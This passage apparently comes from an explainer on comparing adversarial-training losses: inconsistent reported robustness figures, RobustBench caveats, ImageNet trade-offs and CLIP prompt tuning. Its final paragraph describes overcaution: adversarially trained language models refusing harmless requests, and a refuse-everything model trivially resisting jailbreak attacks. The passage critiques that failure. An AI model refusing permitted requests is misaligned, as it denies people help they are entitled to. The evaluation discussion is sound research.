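The MAIL entry, for example, lists 39.60% AutoAttack accuracy with a PreActResNet-18. With the very similar ResNet-18, MAIL's developers reported 44.22% for one version and 50.60% for another, so the method could rank near the bottom or near the top, depending on the figure used. Even the comparison with ReBAT depends on the source. Extended RPAT reaches 51.00%, which beats the 50.72% that Wang and Liu list for ReBAT but not the 51.13% that ReBAT's developers reported.

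RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues introduced in 2021, partly solves this problem by testing all entries with AutoAttack. But the entries use different networks and training schedules, and the leading ones increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated images. Pan and Yao point out that a higher rank may therefore reflect a larger network or more data rather than a better training method. They also warn that so much generated data can blur the boundary between training and test data and make networks look more robust than they are.

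AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies much more between networks trained with the same loss than between the four losses in Wang and Liu's comparison, which are within about one point of each other. TRADES reached 47.6% with Wang and Liu's ResNet-18 and about 53% with Sournac and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network reached 73.7% with TRADES, but it had about eight times as many parameters as the WideResNet-34-10 and was trained with hundreds of millions of generated images.

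### Beyond small images

Rankings from CIFAR-10 may not hold on data sets with more classes, such as ImageNet, which has a thousand. In Wang and Liu's experiments, TRADES is 0.9 points more robust than PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 but about half a point less robust on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. TRADES also tends to become unstable more often on the data sets with more classes.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, evaluated 326 existing models on ImageNet and compared adversarially trained models with ordinary versions of the same networks. Adversarial training improved resistance to attacks and to changes of image style, but it lowered clean accuracy and made accuracy and confidence less even across classes. These drawbacks therefore also appear on large images. The comparison treats adversarially trained models as one group, so it does not show which loss has the smallest drawbacks.

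Hesse and colleagues also divide robust accuracy by clean accuracy to make models easier to compare. A model with 80% clean and 40% robust accuracy gets the same score as one with 60% and 30%, although the first is better on both measures. The ratio is useful for studying robustness separately from accuracy, but not for choosing between losses.

For models that connect images and text, a ranking may also depend on whether the test classes appeared in training. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions called *prompts*. *Adversarial prompt tuning* uses attacked images to train only a few numbers that form part of the prompt. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, found that the loss on attacked test images stayed stable for classes seen in training but rose steadily for new ones. In ordinary robust overfitting, by contrast, robustness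 also declines on the training classes.

They illustrate a possible cause with two features. In training, the positive class is centred at (1.5, 3) and the negative class at (−1.5, −3). A classifier can use both features, but the second separates the classes by a wider margin. For new classes, the sign of the second feature flips, so positive examples are centred at (1.5, −3). A classifier with weights of 1.5 and 3 gives that point a score of 2.25 − 9 = −6.75 and misclassifies it even without an attack.

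Chen and colleagues try to prevent this by training additional decoy prompts to learn such shortcuts, while a penalty keeps the main prompt's direction different from theirs. They report better robustness on new classes. Early stopping based on the training classes would not be enough, because the robust loss on those classes does not reflect the decline.

Adversarial training may harm language models that answer questions in a different way, by making them refuse harmless requests. Attacks on these models often try to obtain an answer that the model should refuse to give. A model that refuses every request would resist all such attacks, like the image classifier that always answers "cat". A fair comparison of training methods would therefore have to count refusals of harmless requests as well as successful attacks. The image results and the earlier experiments on spam and film reviews cannot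 show which loss would do best on that measure, because those models only classify inputs and cannot refuse a request.
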